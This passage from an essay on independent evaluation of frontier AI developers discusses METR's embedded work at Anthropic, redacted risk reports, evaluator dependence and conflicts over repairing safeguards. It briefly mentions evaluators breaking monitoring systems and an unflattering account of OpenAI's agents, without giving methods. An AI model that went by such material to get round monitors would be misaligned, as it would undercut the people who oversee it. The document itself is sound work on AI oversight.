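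Faculty, the AI business of the consulting company Accenture, will also evaluate Anthropic's models, under a different arrangement. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says Accenture and Anthropic each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years to build capacity for such work. Accenture is probably too large to depend on Anthropic, but the people who run the evaluation business will want the partnership to last. Anthropic acknowledges there is no settled system for funding independent evaluation.

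Anthropic also decides whether evaluators stay. Gyges (2026) answers "No" in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, arguing that METR has too few staff and too many ties to Anthropic, and that Anthropic can revoke whatever authority METR has. The last point is hard to dispute while the arrangement is voluntary. Anthropic's promise not to veto a report protects METR's current findings, but METR can make no further findings if Anthropic ends its access.

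A public commitment makes outside evaluators harder to remove. If Anthropic dismissed METR after a harsh report, journalists and competitors would notice. A developer could instead keep the evaluators but share less with them, which would be harder to detect from outside. Evaluators therefore need the right to disclose what they asked for and did not get.

### What close access revealed about Anthropic

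METR's work at Anthropic gives some idea of what deep access can add. From mid-August to late October 2026, METR examined internal data and interviewed employees to find out how much AI was speeding up the company's development of new models. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) that this work was separate from the embedded evaluators.

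METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, and its researchers thought AI was a large part of the reason. According to NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, METR found that the company had made as much progress on benchmarks in the past year as in the two years from October 2023.

METR also read the private version of Anthropic's August risk report. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the models the company had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe. But METR thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research.

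The public and private versions differed in tone. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) notes that the public version said AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, Anthropic's central estimate was just below 2. The company said a higher figure was plausible, but thought its estimate was more likely too high than too low. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the private indicators. The public statement was not false, but someone who read only that version would not have known how close to 2 the company thought the factor was.

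Readers still cannot check most of METR's reasoning. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR could freely share its main conclusions about risk, and it published a table showing which important evidence it could and could not discuss.

McCandlish accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. He argued that publishing the causes of the speed-up would help other companies go faster, and so increase the risk that METR was worried about. He acknowledged that Anthropic also has a commercial reason to keep its methods secret, but this does not make his argument wrong.

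Redactions are a bigger problem for an estimate of research speed than for a demonstrated weakness. If METR says it broke a monitoring system, another tester with access can try the same thing. But METR says much of the redacted evidence on research speed had several plausible interpretations, and its own staff disagreed about some of them. Anthropic could let a second evaluator study the same material before reading METR's answer, which would check the conclusion without making the evidence public.

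### Does dependence soften the reports?

The most direct evidence of softened findings comes from METR itself. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, a pilot assessment of risks at several companies, says that METR's work relies on strong relationships with companies and that this affected the pilot's design and some decisions along the way. METR set a relatively high bar for contesting redactions, tried not to invite comparisons between companies on safety or capability, and in some cases left out unflattering claims because they were "neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant" to its main assessment.

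METR stands by its conclusions, and a careful author should leave out a weak and irrelevant claim. It is unclear whether METR applied the same standard to weak claims that made a company look good. If it cut only the unflattering ones, the report could be too mild even if every sentence in it is accurate.

METR also offered companies a "silent exit". If this allowed a company to withdraw without publicity, the published report might cover only companies that expected to do well, making it a poor basis for judging the industry as a whole. METR could remove most of this problem by committing to name every company that withdrew, but fewer companies might have joined a first pilot on those terms.

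Personal ties could have a similar effect. Gyges quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Accountants' ethical rules treat such closeness as a familiarity threat, and Gyges thinks METR would probably have to withdraw under the standard for financial auditors. An evaluator embedded in a developer is likely to grow even closer to its staff. According to Clubic, Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with the METR team as they would with a colleague.

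Measures that protect a developer's secrets may also remove a check on overly lenient findings. METR's *How We Protect Confidential Information* (2026) explains that information about unreleased models goes only to the researchers directly involved, who refer to it by codename. At Anthropic, even METR researchers who work with the company on other projects cannot see the embedded team's work. These restrictions make leaks less likely, but they leave fewer colleagues who know enough to tell the team that its draft is too lenient.

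METR's record since then counts against the stronger version of Gyges' claim. It disagreed publicly with Anthropic about the warning threshold and disclosed how much the company had redacted. It also published an embarrassing account of OpenAI's agents, although OpenAI has given it access and tokens. An organisation that said only what developers wanted to hear would not have done these things. METR's reports might still be harsher if it needed nothing from the companies, but nobody has an equally well-informed report from a team without such ties to compare them with.

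In Gujarat, pollution auditors reported more truthfully under a system that included random assignment and payment from a central pool. To compare newcomers with evaluators who had worked with a company for years, AI developers could in principle pay into a fund that randomly assigned two evaluators to the same question and gave them equal access. If the long-standing evaluators regularly reported less, that would suggest familiarity was softening their reports, though experience could explain part of the difference.

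### Rules for evaluators, and the problem of repairs

Few of the terms in these cases come from law. Companies including Anthropic pledged in the voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence to work with independent external auditors or evaluators. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, November 2026) proposed legislation covering risk assessments, testing and auditing, and embedded evaluators, among other matters. A legal duty to admit evaluators would answer part of Gyges' objection, because Anthropic could no longer end the arrangement at will. It would not make the evaluators independent if each company could still replace them with friendlier ones.

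The day before Anthropic announced its terms, METR proposed that developers allow private interviews with staff and timely publication, and let evaluators disclose redactions and limits on access, according to NDTV. OpenAI's summer pilot would have failed this standard because the evaluators could not disclose redactions. A rule about disclosure does not replace a rule about scope, since the Hugging Face investigation could have met the requirement for openness and still covered only one week.

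OpenAI's *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI* lists what outside evaluations should disclose, including which system the evaluators tested, what tools and resources they had, how they brought out the model's abilities, and how they checked the results. With these details, a reader can judge how hard the evaluators searched. To judge whether they had reasons to be lenient, the reader also needs to know who chose them, what they received from the developer, and who could change their report.

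Evaluators face a further conflict if they help with repairs, and practice varies. When the US government signed its first testing agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic in 2024, NIST said that its institute, now CAISI, planned to give both companies feedback on possible safety improvements. Amodei describes embedded evaluators as checking, reporting and assessing, but does not mention repairs.

Banning evaluators from helping the developer at all would waste much of the benefit of close access. After weeks in a company's code, they may know better than its engineers why a safeguard failed, and explaining it poses little risk to their judgement. The self-review threat becomes serious when they design the repair and later certify that it works. Under the accountants' rules, having another evaluator from the same organisation certify the repair would not be a sufficient check.

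Embedded evaluators could help to shape the safeguards they evaluate without noticing. Someone who works at Anthropic's offices and talks to its engineers every day will sometimes suggest a fix in conversation, and no report will mention it. After a year, neither side may remember which safeguards the evaluators influenced. A short log of such advice would let Anthropic send each affected fix to a different evaluator. The company is already working with three organisations and talking to others, so it could arrange this without waiting for a law.
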